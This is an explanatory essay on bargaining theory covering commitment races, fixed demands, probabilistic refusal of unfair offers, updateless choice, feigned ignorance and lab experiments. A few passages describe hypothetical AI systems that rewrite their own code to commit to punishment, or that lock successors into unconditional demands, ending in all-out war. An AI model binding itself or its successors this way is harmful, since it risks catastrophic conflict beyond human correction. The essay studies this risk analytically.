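In 2009 Wei Dai, who helped develop updateless decision theory, asked Yudkowsky why anyone would build a sophisticated agent if simple ones do better against it. Yudkowsky was then working on a related theory, timeless decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as determining what every program that reasons the same way will choose. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its own action causes, so it always defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

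In Dai's game, an organizer supplies two timeless programs, the player supplies a third, and the organizer picks two of the three to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The timeless programs are told what the third program is, but not whether they are facing it. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each program 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If the third program always defects, each timeless program has an even chance of meeting its twin or the defector. Since the twins make the same choice, cooperating gives them an average of 2.5 and defecting gives them 1, so they cooperate. The defector therefore gets 6 against them, while a third timeless program would have received 5.

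Yudkowsky first suggested that the timeless programs might defect whenever the player submits a defector, to give players a reason to submit something better. Dai replied that this only creates a second equilibrium, and that nothing determines which one the players reach. A player could also make the submitted program look exactly like one that had been simple from the start, so the other programs couldn't single it out for punishment. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, answered that the disguise would lose its value if many agents adopted it, because the others would come to suspect every simple program.

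Yudkowsky's main answer was that the timeless programs risk playing against a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If the risk is small enough, they should go on cooperating, and the cardboard's occasional wins don't make it smarter. An "authorless piece of cardboard" really does move first, because nothing about it depends on who will read it, though it also can't adapt to anything. But a player who writes "D" on a card because he expects readers to give way has already reasoned about those readers. They can respond to his plan as well as to his card, so it is doubtful that he moved first. Yudkowsky conceded that his theory didn't yet settle which of two agents comes first in this logical sense.

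The distinction helps Ann only if she can tell whether Bob wrote "return 9" with her in mind or the program would have existed anyway, but its text is the same in both cases. If she doesn't read his program, she doesn't need to know which case she is in.

### Commitment races

If both sides see the advantage of being fixed before the other is, they may race to commit. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, makes the argument about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. It has five steps:

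1. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment once it knows about it, because by then giving in has the better consequences.
2. It also makes demands and threats of its own whenever it expects the other side to give in and not retaliate.
3. When two such agents meet, the one whose commitment is in place before it learns of the other's can therefore get much more.
4. Each agent has a reason to commit as soon as possible, before it has learned much about the other or thought the matter through.
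5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other can lock in positions that are disastrous for both.

Kokotajlo's "first" refers to the order in which each agent learns about the other and makes its own choices, not to clock time. An agent gives way only to commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so refusing to look gives it some of the advantage of being early without having to hurry. It can spend years thinking about bargaining in general without being pressured by a commitment the other side made long ago.

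This can end badly even if the agents aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above Nash's solution to the bargaining problem as bullying, while the other uses a solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. Both solutions split ten dollars evenly between Ann and Bob, but they can differ in less symmetrical cases. When the systems meet years later, each finds that the other is demanding too much, and they end up in all-out war.

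Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit is strongest early on, when the agents know least. Together they would gain by waiting and learning more, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other. This is a reply to the seemingly natural objection that capable agents would see the problem coming and choose better commitments.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why advanced AI might be different. Software can bind itself permanently by changing its own code, while very few people can keep a lifelong vow of revenge, and a commitment is easier to believe if others can observe the thinking behind it. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or may care little about their reputation. And people do fight, particularly where no authority can stop them. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as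 a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to do it.

Kokotajlo described the claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, although he added in 2020 that he thought the problem was among the most important to think about. The argument depends mostly on its first step. An agent that is willing to lose money by refusing an unfair demand doesn't reward early commitment in the same way. The argument also doesn't show how many fixed demands a population of negotiators would produce, or how large those demands would be.

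### What survives when fixed demands meet readers

*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) gives some answers to both questions, using an economic model of a population whose members bargain in pairs and can recognize each other's strategies. Obstinate agents make the same demand of everyone, while sophisticated agents adapt to the demand they expect from their opponent. Strategies that earn more become more common over time.

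Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm*, set out the model in detail and call the second kind of agent responsive. A responsive agent takes whatever an obstinate opponent leaves, and splits evenly with another responsive agent. With ten dollars at stake, three of the possible strategies earn the following:

| Strategy | Against a fixed five | Against a responsive agent | Against a fixed nine |
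|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed demand of five | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Responsive | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Fixed demand of nine | 0 | 9 | 0 |

If every agent in a population reads its opponent's commitments and responds to them, each earns five dollars. A newcomer who always demands nine dollars earns nine, so such a population attracts agents who exploit it with fixed demands.

The population can also include agents with a fixed demand of five. If *r* is the share who are responsive, a newcomer with a higher fixed demand *d* gets *d* from each responsive agent and nothing from the rest, for an average of *rd*. The greediest newcomer demands all ten dollars and averages 10*r*, which is less than five only if *r* is below one half. So greedy newcomers fail if more than half the population has a fixed demand of five. These mixtures are the only stable ones, and in all of them every bargain ends in an even split.

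Ellingsen's result supports part of the case for not looking. Readers survive only where non-readers outnumber them and make greedy demands unprofitable. But the surviving non-readers demand five rather than nine, and they gain nothing extra from being obstinate, since the readers around them also earn five.

All this holds when everyone knows how much money there is to divide. When the amount is uncertain enough, Ellingsen found that sophisticated agents appear together with greedy obstinate ones, and some bargains fail. A fixed demand that suits a large sum is too high for a small one, so agents gain something by adapting. The presence of agents who adapt then makes greedy demands worthwhile again.

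The even split can break down even when the amount is known. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents over 50,000 rounds of bargaining. The agents occasionally copied more successful strategies, and 1% of these updates produced a random strategy instead. When agents could only make fixed demands, nearly all of them soon demanded half. When they could also be responsive, the even split lasted for long stretches and then collapsed.

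In one run, the share of responsive agents drifted upward, since they earned exactly as much as agents with a fixed demand of half. Around round 23,000, a few agents happened to start demanding everything. They had many responsive agents to exploit, so the greedy strategy spread until it wiped out the other two. The greedy agents then had only each other to bargain with, and almost every bargain failed. The even split took nearly 10,000 rounds to return.

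The damage depended on how the agents learned. With updates every 50 rounds, agents who copied the best of five others earned an average of 0.297 of the amount at stake, compared with the average of 0.5 that each side gets from an agreement. Agents who copied the best of the whole population earned 0.46, because a failed norm didn't last as long.

### When both sides stop looking

Two agents that each demand nine without looking get nothing. The advantage of not looking depends on an opponent who does look, or who at least holds back because he knows that Ann isn't looking. Suppose that Ann and Bob each decide in advance whether to read the other and adapt, or to demand nine without reading anything. If both read, assume that they split evenly. Each cell shows Ann's payoff first:

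| | Bob reads and adapts | Bob demands nine |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann reads and adapts** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **Ann demands nine** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken, with reading in place of swerving. It has two equilibria in which only one side reads and a third in which both randomize. If the other side demands nine with probability *p*, reading pays 5 − 4*p* on average and demanding nine pays 9 − 9*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.8, so both sides demand nine at once 64% of the time, and each averages only $1.80.

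A smaller fixed demand does much less harm. If the choice is between reading and demanding six, the same calculation gives *p* = 0.2, so the demands clash 4% of the time and each side averages $4.80. Two fixed demands of five never clash, which is why Ellingsen's fair non-readers can do well together. The case for not looking is therefore strongest for a negotiator who also asks for no more than the other side is likely to leave.

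### Commitments before an ultimatum game

Many people seem to behave roughly like this when real money is at stake. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over 12 euros. Each student played 16 rounds in the same role, with a different opponent each time. The proposer offered a split and the responder set a minimum acceptable offer. If the offer fell short of the minimum, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

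Each student played one of three versions. The first was an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the proposer made an offer without seeing the responder's minimum. In the second, the responder could first commit to a binding minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the third, both players could make binding commitments at the same time, without seeing each other's.

In the second version, a responder who cares only about money should commit to 10 euros. The proposer would then have to offer 10 and keep 2, which is no worse than a failed deal. The prediction for the third version is the same, because a proposer who is at all unsure what the responder will commit to does best to wait, see the commitment, and make an offer that just meets it. Proposers who wait are in the position of Slepnev's predictor, and the theory predicts that they will end up with 2 euros.

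The responders used their power, but nowhere near that fully. Their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, and no responder committed to 10. Proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game were considerably more aggressive, trying to keep 10 euros or more on 39 occasions.

By the final rounds, responders who could commit earned about 2.3 euros more than those in the ordinary game, while proposers earned about the same in both. Most of the responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely in the second version than in the ordinary game, and 26 points more likely in the third. Proposers and responders earned essentially the same on average in the second version, although Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders earned more.

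The third version, in which both sides could commit, comes closest to testing whether proposers do better when they can do more than read the responder's commitment and adapt to it. Proposers committed too, although the theory predicted they would wait, and by the late rounds nearly all commitments on both sides were for 5 or 6 euros. Compared with the version in which only responders could commit, responders committed to about 0.34 euros less and proposers earned about 0.38 euros more. Both differences are in the direction that Schelling's argument suggests, but they are small because responders had asked for little more than half even when only they could commit.

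Chlaß and Miettinen think the responders held back partly because a modest commitment leaves the proposer some room to choose, and proposers repay this with fairer offers. They also found signs that some participants cared about both sides having similar opportunities. The prediction of 10 euros assumes an opponent with neither motive, such as a program written only to maximize its own payoff.

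## The case for reading everything and refusing unfair demands

Ann settled for one dollar because she read Bob's "return 9" and gave way to it. She could have avoided this by changing how she responded, instead of by not looking at his program. Suppose she accepts a demand for nine only half the time, and otherwise demands five, so that both get nothing. Demanding nine then earns Bob $4.50 on average, less than he would get by asking for five. If he knows this beforehand, he has no reason to ask for nine, and Ann loses nothing by being able to read his code.

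On this view, knowledge harms only agents that respond to it badly. What an agent needs is a policy that makes unfair demands unprofitable.

### Refusing just often enough

In an ultimatum game, Ann is the responder and regards five dollars as fair. If she accepts anything above zero, she invites an offer of one dollar, but a rule of refusing everything below five works only if the proposer agrees about what is fair. Yudkowsky points out that with that rule, two people who considered $5 and $4.99 fair would get nothing because of a one-cent difference.

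His suggestion is to accept any offer of five or more, and to accept lower offers with a probability that falls as they get worse. Let *q* be an offer below five and *p*(*q*) the probability that Ann accepts it. The proposer keeps 10 − *q* if she accepts and nothing if she refuses, so he averages (10 − *q*) × *p*(*q*). A fair offer would earn him five. To make sure that a low offer earns him less, Ann needs

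*p*(*q*) < 5 / (10 − *q*)

If he offers four, he is trying to keep six, so she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. A commenter on the online post *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* derives the same limit for any sum. If *x* is the fraction offered, she must accept with a probability below 1 / (2(1 − *x*)).

At exactly 5/6, the proposer would earn the same from offering four as from offering five. Yudkowsky gets slightly below the limit by raising the fraction to the power 1.01:

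*p*(*q*) = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

| Offer to Ann | Limit on acceptance | Acceptance under the formula | Proposer's average | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5/6 (83.3%) | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 5/7 (71.4%) | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 5/8 (62.5%) | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 5/9 (55.6%) | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The proposer loses only a cent or so by making a low offer, while Ann loses a good deal. She only wants to ensure that he gains nothing by offering less than five, not to punish him or make their earnings equal. Harsher policies would also achieve this, such as accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, which is 40% for an offer of four. Five would still be the proposer's best offer, but she would refuse even that half the time. The limit in the table marks the most forgiving policy that never rewards a low offer.

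That forgiveness can fail if even a few responders are softer than Ann. In Yudkowsky's example, responders accept an offer of three 70% of the time, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average. Suppose some responders are "doves" who accept it 90% of the time, earning him $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove and the proposer can't tell which, he does better to offer three than to split evenly. The others then have to refuse more often to compensate.

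People refuse unfair offers more often than the formula requires. With the acceptance rates given earlier, a $4 offer earned the proposer $4.74 on average and a $3 offer earned $3.15. Yudkowsky suggests this harshness may be sensible where doves are common. But responders who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose obvious answers are wrong, accepted $4 about 92% of the time. With these responders, a $4 offer earned the proposer $5.52 on average and a fair offer earned $4.95, so proposers gained by making them mildly unfair offers.

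### The same rule against a fixed nine

In the demand game, Ann can give way to "return 9" by demanding one, or refuse by demanding five. If she gives way 55% of the time, Bob averages $4.95 by demanding nine, slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split. Demanding nine would earn him more than an even split if she gave way more than 5/9 of the time, as it did against Slepnev's predictor.

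Her policy changes the choice between reading and demanding nine, which was a game of Chicken when readers always gave way:

| | Bob reads and often refuses | Bob demands nine |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann reads and often refuses** | 5, 5 | 0.55, 4.95 |
| **Ann demands nine** | 4.95, 0.55 | 0, 0 |

Reading now earns each player more than demanding nine, whatever the other does, so both read and both get five dollars.

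The table leaves out the option of reading and always giving way. That also earns five dollars against a reader, and it earns a dollar instead of 55 cents against a demand of nine dollars. So a policy of refusing earns Ann more only if it affects what Bob demands.

Ann needs to refuse only rarely when a clash would be very damaging. Take a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves and average 2 each. If the other driver insists on going straight, Ann can swerve 97% of the time. He then averages 1.85, less than he would get from the coin toss. However, going straight the other 3% of the time raises Ann's own average loss from 1 to almost 4, which is a large increase to accept if he was never going to be deterred.

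### Bargaining with a different idea of fairness

Yudkowsky proposed an earlier form of this idea in 2013, for agents that honestly disagree about what is fair. Imagine four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used before. If Ann and Bob cooperate throughout, each gets 12, and if they defect throughout, each gets 8. Bob offers to cooperate in three rounds if Ann cooperates in all four, which would give her 9 and him 14. That is better for her than 8, but if she accepts, everyone who can read her code will offer her the same deal.

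Suppose Bob sincerely believes that 11 for Ann and 13 for himself would be fair. If she accepts that, she gives other agents a reason to develop similar beliefs. But she can safely accept a deal that gives her 10 and him 11. He gets less than the 12 he would have had from her fair deal, so he gains nothing by disagreeing about what is fair, and both still get more than 8. Her rule is to accept less than her fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would from the deal she considers fair.

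*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) quotes a description of how this might work in practice. Each side starts from the deal it considers fair, say 100 each, and then lists fallback deals that are worse for both, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Unless one side's idea of fairness is very skewed, the two lists should overlap. An ultimatum game has no such fallback deals, but a lottery can create them on average. A five-in-six chance of a 6–4 split is worth $5 to the proposer and $3.33 to Ann.

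The remaining $1.67 is wasted. Yudkowsky was responding to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give agents no reason to lie about their preferences. He accepted some waste to remove the reason to lie, and tried to keep the waste small.

### Choosing a policy before learning anything

Suppose the proposer offers Ann four dollars, and her random number means she has to refuse. By refusing, she gives up four dollars and gets nothing in return. An agent that reconsiders at this point will accept, and a proposer who can read its code will know that it always accepts.

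An updateless agent can follow through on a policy without an outside commitment. In the usual example, someone who can predict Ann very reliably tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks her for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs her $100. Most decision theories then advise her to keep the money, which means she would not have received the $1,000 if the coin had landed tails. The updateless agent pays because it still judges the policy by its value before the toss.

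In the ultimatum game, the offer takes the place of the coin. Before any offer arrives, Ann can see that a policy of sometimes refusing four dollars will lead a well-informed proposer to offer five. An updateless Ann still follows that policy for the same reason after she is offered four, since learning the offer doesn't change the standard by which she chooses.

Defenders of updateless choice think it removes any reason to prefer ignorance. Every policy open to an agent that can't read Bob's code is also open to one that can, since a reader can ignore what it read and, for example, demand five whatever Bob's program is. The reader's best policy must therefore be at least as good as the best policy of an agent that can't read the code. If Schelling's parachutist were updateless, he could leave his receiver on, listen to the counteroffer, and stay where he was.

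The case for reading everything and refusing unfair demands depends on two conditions. First, nobody may penalize the agent just for having the information, regardless of how the agent uses it. Second, the other side has to know the agent's policy or be able to work it out. A resolution to ignore what one hears is harder for the other side to understand than a broken receiver.

People can make their policies known through reputation. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes refusing a four-dollar offer 17% of the time as a way to become known for following a systematic policy, rather than for being usefully irrational. The difference matters because, as Yudkowsky notes, someone who throws a tantrum for strategic reasons might as easily throw one to get nine dollars as to get five.

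*Probabilistic Negotiation*, another online post, reports a real attempt. An employee at a financial technology company told the boss the probability of staying after each possible performance rating: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for below average and 50% for being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss never saw the roll and declined an offer to make it verifiable. The employee ran a risk analytics team, and one commenter warned that in most other workplaces the same move would look like a nasty game and damage trust.

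### Why five and not nine

Updateless choice doesn't by itself lead to an even split. Yudkowsky considers an updateless responder facing a proposer who reads her policy and makes the best response to it. Her best policy is to refuse anything below nine dollars, and the proposer will then offer nine. If both players are updateless, each wants the other to adapt to their policy, and neither has an obvious claim to go first. When he wrote this in 2016, Yudkowsky knew of no formal theory that derived a solution.

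The five comes from a separate idea of fairness, such as the Shapley value. A greedy responder could use the same kind of formula with nine instead of five, accepting an offer of *q* with a probability just under 1 / (10 − *q*). She would accept an even split less than 20% of the time, and a proposer who cared only about money would offer nine.

A responder who tries to get more than half this way can end up with less. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asks why a responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. The proposer's best offer would then be two thirds of the money, but the responder would accept it only 44% of the time and average $2.96. A better-designed acceptance curve avoids that problem, but a proposer can also refuse to reward unfair demands. Yudkowsky suggests that a proposer who faces a responder known to accept only $9 should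 offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The responder refuses the $1 and averages $4.50, less than if she had settled for $5.

Refusing an unfair offer therefore looks a lot like making a threat. "Offer me five or we both get nothing" has the same form as "offer me nine or we both get nothing", so an agent that never gives in to threats might seem bound to ignore both. Defenders of the policy answer that only the second demands more than a fair share. The payoffs don't determine what is fair, so this answer requires a standard from outside the game, and two agents that hold firm to different standards may both get nothing.

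### When neither side wants to respond

The formula deters Bob only if he takes Ann's policy into account when he chooses his demand. DiGiovanni asks why Ann should be confident that he will. She isn't choosing her own policy in response to his, because she doesn't want him to exploit her. Bob may reason the same way, ignore her policy, and commit to a high demand because he expects many agents to give way.

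According to DiGiovanni, refusing unfair demands solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt this policy or the other side makes a best response to it. He finds neither assumption plausible. Two agents with the same decision theory may still model the situation differently, or have learned about bargaining from different opponents. If both avoid being influenced by the other's demand, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, and each will go straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve.

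Ann faces a trade-off between bargaining power and responding well. The more her action depends on what she learns about Bob, the better she can adapt to him and avoid conflict if he won't give way, but the more he can steer her. She can't escape this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what she learned, Bob can steer it too, and if it doesn't, she might as well have fixed her action in advance. Her best policy as a reader is at least as good as her best policy as a non-reader, but which policy is best depends on her beliefs about the people she will meet, and Bob's beliefs may differ from hers.

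One reply is that Ann can take Bob's commitment into account without rewarding it. She can first try to coordinate with him on a plan that she considers fair. If she finds that he has committed to going straight, she can go straight often enough that he would have done better to coordinate. But Bob can do the same, and can punish Ann if her idea of fairness is too far from his. As before, how much either gains from holding out depends on what each initially expected of the other.

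The disagreement continued in April 2026, when the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda. It describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, each before it can verify what the other has done. Each could make its demand revocable, so that it drops the demand if the other's turns out to be incompatible. But each may expect the other to exploit a revocable demand, and so keep its own unconditional. Withdrawing only some of the time, as Ann does, would make that exploitation unprofitable, but it wouldn't change a demand the other AI had already locked in.

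DiGiovanni raises a further objection to the 2013 proposal, with its lists of fallback deals. Suppose Bob is confident that Ann would back down without a fight. If he agrees to use the lists, she knows that a disagreement will hurt her less and may start by asking for more, so he declines. She could promise not to ask for more, but he would have to verify what she would have demanded if he had declined. DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects that these arguments don't establish it.

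### Discovering something the plan left out

An updateless agent always acts on what looked best at the start, even if its beliefs then were poor. *The Commitment Races problem* compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and someone has to decide how long to think first. Kokotajlo adds that when he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but some years later he was glad he hadn't been able to bind himself.

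Open-minded updatelessness, a proposal from 2023, covers cases where an agent discovers a possibility it had never considered. Its main example is another game of Chicken. Ann gets 0 if she goes straight and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. He moves first, but he can predict her policy perfectly. If her policy is to go straight whatever he does, he will foresee this and swerve, so she adopts that policy and expects to get 0.

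Suppose it hasn't occurred to a driver that some drivers go straight no matter what. Then she sees the other driver going straight, which her beliefs had ruled out. If she sticks to her plan, they crash.

An open-minded Ann asks instead what probability, *c*, she should have given to such drivers at the outset if she had thought of them. Going straight would have been worth −10*c* on average, because she crashes into the stubborn drivers and gets 0 against the others. Swerving whenever the other driver goes straight would have been worth −1, because the ordinary drivers would foresee it and go straight too. So she swerves if *c* is more than one in ten. An agent that swerved just because a car was coming toward it would do so even if *c* were one in a thousand, and every ordinary driver would take advantage of it.

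If *c* is above one in ten, an ordinary driver can still exploit Ann by going straight just to make her think of stubborn drivers. She will then swerve and get −1 instead of 0. The proposal's supporters accept this because Ann would also have chosen to swerve if she had known about stubborn drivers from the start. Under a stricter version, she keeps her original plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit her, but she then crashes into drivers who really won't swerve.

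Critics say the race starts again here, because if surprising behavior can change what Ann thinks she should have believed, others have a reason to surprise her early. DiGiovanni grants that open-mindedness would free agents from commitments they made by oversight, for example because they had never considered some other impartial way to divide the money. But it wouldn't help two agents who have thought of everything and still prefer not to be influenced by each other.

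### Where fixed demands come from

Refusing a demand deters nobody and only costs the responder money if the demand would have been the same whatever her policy was. The "take 9" on a rock that nobody left for Ann to find is one such demand. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* imagines another, a "5%-Bot" that offers 5% without thinking, and concludes that even an updateless responder should accept. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a proposer who fixed a low offer before hearing whom he would be playing against, so the curve the responder had published could not influence it.

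Defenders of refusal answer that the proposer who committed early, like the player who writes "D" on a card, had a reason for his choice, most likely that he expected responders to give in. They therefore see his offer as a threat, even if he never thought about Ann in particular. Likewise, if Yudkowsky thought somebody had designed a robot to accept only nine dollars, he would give in to it at most 55% of the time.

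People seem to make a similar distinction. Yudkowsky cites a 2003 study by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, in which responders were far more likely to accept a $2 offer when the rules prevented the proposer from offering more.

Ann often can't tell a designed demand from a natural one, but she can still work out when refusing is worth it. Say that she faces a population of opponents who would all demand nine from someone who gives way. A share *s* of them would ask for only five if they knew she refused, and the rest would demand nine regardless. Giving way earns her one dollar. Refusing according to the formula earns her five from the first group and about 55 cents from the second:

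5*s* + 0.55(1 − *s*)

This is more than one dollar if *s* is above about 10%. For a demand that leaves her *q* dollars, the required share is about *q*/10, so 40% of her opponents must be deterrable before refusing a demand for six earns her more than accepting it. The policy is therefore easiest to justify against the greediest demands. To refuse mildly unfair ones, Ann has to believe that a large part of the population can be deterred.

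The same calculation applies to a negotiator who doesn't look and always demands five. She gets five dollars from opponents who adjust to her and nothing from those who don't, so she needs a share *q*/5 of opponents to adjust, or 20% against demands for nine and 80% against demands for six. Not looking requires twice as many deterrable opponents as reading and sometimes refusing. This comparison assumes that Bob can learn Ann's policy as easily as he can learn that she isn't looking. If he can tell that she has read his demand but not how she will respond, he may demand nine anyway.

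## Can feigned ignorance help?

Bob demands nine dollars only if he expects Ann to learn of it. She might read his demand and let him believe that she hasn't. She would have the information without needing a policy of refusing money. Schelling's parachutist could likewise claim to have a broken receiver and keep listening.

A bargainer who feigns ignorance knows something but makes the other side believe she doesn't. With strategic ignorance, she really doesn't know it, because the knowledge would weaken her position. Bob may be unable to tell whether Ann's ignorance is feigned or real, but her situation after he makes his demand is very different in the two cases.

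### Four cases

Suppose Bob writes down a binding demand and Ann writes hers afterward. Both consider five the natural demand for someone who can't see the other's number. Bob's demand then depends on what he thinks Ann will see and how he thinks she will respond.

| Ann's situation | Bob demands | Ann demands | Ann receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't see his demand, and he knows this | 5 | 5 | 5 |
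| She sees it, but he believes she can't | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| She sees it, and he knows this | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| She sees it, but he knows she is bound to demand five anyway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the second and third rows, Ann has the same information and takes whatever Bob leaves. Her payoffs differ by four dollars only because Bob's beliefs differ. She does slightly better in the second row than in the first, because if Bob cautiously asks for four, she will see his demand and take six. In the fourth row, Bob knows that Ann has read his demand, but he gains nothing from knowing it. Ann loses money only when Bob expects her both to see his demand and to give way to it.

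### Knowing, and being known to know

Game theorists noticed long ago that giving only one player more information can lower that player's equilibrium payoff. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that this observation rests on a faulty comparison, because Bob knows whether he is playing the game in which Ann sees his demand or the one in which she doesn't. To isolate the effect of her information, one has to place both games inside a larger game in which Bob doesn't know which of the two he is playing. Neyman proved that a player whose information alone improves in this way can't be worse off at equilibrium.

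In one version of the demand game, a coin flip determines whether Ann sees Bob's demand, and only Ann sees how the coin lands. Bob has to choose one demand for both cases, so seeing it can only help Ann.

Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied how much an outsider can influence a game through information alone. The outsider, or "maven", knows something relevant to the players but doesn't take part. They defined the set of outcomes that the maven can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players.

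A small card game shows how much depends on who knows about the message. A face-down card is equally likely to be red or black. Ann names a color aloud, and then Bob names one. If they name the same color, each gets two dollars. If they name different colors, whoever is right gets six and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Bob gets two dollars by repeating Ann's color but averages three by naming the other one, so he names the other one and both average three.

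Now the maven shows Ann the card in front of Bob. She names the true color, Bob repeats it, and each gets two dollars. Her knowledge costs them a dollar each. If the maven instead shows her the card secretly, Bob still names the other color, and she gets six dollars.

Bob may also only suspect that Ann has seen the card. If he thinks the chance is *p*, naming the other color pays him 3(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is better than the two dollars he gets by repeating her color as long as *p* is below one third. Below that level, Ann gets six dollars if she has seen the card and averages three if she hasn't. Above it, Bob repeats her color and she gets two dollars either way. As Neyman's result requires, seeing the card never hurts Ann if Bob's suspicion stays fixed, but a rise in his suspicion can.

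In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues identified a class of games in which more information helps everyone. In these games, all the players agree on a single best outcome. The demand game doesn't meet this condition, because it has eleven efficient splits and the two players rank them in opposite orders.

Being able to read others' decision procedures can help one reader but hurt readers as a group. *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (2007) models a population in which proposers may learn the lowest offer each responder will accept. Every proposer wants this information, but responders end up with a larger share as it becomes more reliable and cheaper, so proposers as a group would do better without it.

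### The same choice in the open and in secret

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested several of these cases with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 15 rounds, a first mover demanded a share of 100 points, and a second mover then made their own demand under the usual rules. The second mover decided beforehand whether to see the first mover's demand. In one version the first mover learned of this decision before making a demand, and in another the decision stayed secret.

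| Second mover's decision | First mover's average demand | Second mover's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, looks | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| Visible, doesn't look | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| Secret, looks | 59.9 | 33.7 |
| Secret, doesn't look | 59.9 | 21.4 |

Second movers who chose not to look earned about 15 points more than those who looked if the first mover knew of their choice, and about 12 points less if the first mover didn't. Because the players chose for themselves, the groups may have differed in other ways, but both gaps are large and in the direction the theory predicts.

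In the secret version, first movers couldn't tell whether the other side had looked, and they demanded 59.9 points on average. The average was almost the same, 60.2, in a further version where second movers always saw the demand and everyone knew it. It seems that people who lack evidence either way assume that anyone who can look will do so. If Ann wants to feign ignorance, then, it isn't enough that Bob doesn't know whether she has looked. She has to persuade him that she hasn't, which he is inclined to doubt.

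People took time to discover the advantage of visibly not looking. Fewer than 40% of second movers declined to look in the first round, compared with more than 85% by the end. Those who had earned more after not looking were more likely to decline again. In the secret version, most players looked from the start, and players declined to look in only about 18% of decisions.

First movers asked for about 60 points, although one might expect them to demand nearly everything from someone who would see their demand. They asked for less because second movers often refused to give way. In the version where second movers always saw the demand, about 22% of them answered a demand for 65 by asking for more than the 35 points left, and 70% answered a demand for 80 by asking for more than the 20 left.

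Poulsen and Tan (2006), in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, found a similar mixture of motives. Responders set a minimum acceptable offer, and proposers could learn it for free before making an offer. A proposer who cares only about money should look and then offer exactly the minimum, and responders who expect this should ask for almost everything. About a third of proposers stayed uninformed and offered half. Most of those who looked refused to offer more than half, even when the responder's minimum was higher. Being able to look therefore cost proposers only a little on average, but an earlier version of the work, *Can Information Backfire?* (2004), reports that it also made bargaining less efficient.

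More proposers looked as the rounds went by. This makes sense if the other side can't respond to the decision whether to look, as in the secret version in Copenhagen, because a proposer who doesn't look then gives up useful information without gaining bargaining power.

### How sure Bob has to be

Bob doesn't need to be certain that Ann will see his demand and give way. Let *q* be the probability that she does both, and suppose that she otherwise demands five. Demanding nine then earns Bob 9*q* on average, which beats a safe five only if *q* is above 5/9 (about 56%), the same threshold as against Slepnev's predictor. For a smaller demand *d*, the threshold is 5/*d*, or about 83% for a demand of six. The threshold is higher for smaller demands because Bob risks the same five dollars for a smaller gain.

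The probability *q* is Bob's estimate of the chance that Ann has read his demand, multiplied by his estimate of the chance that a reader gives way. If these are 70% and 80%, *q* is 56% and he is almost indifferent. Ann can push *q* below the threshold by lowering either estimate.

So Ann doesn't have to convince Bob that she never looks. If she always gives way to what she sees but looks only 55% of the time, and he can't tell when, he averages $4.95 by demanding $9, and she averages 55 cents. They would average the same under probabilistic refusal, where she always looks but gives way only 55% of the time, because *q* is the same under both policies.

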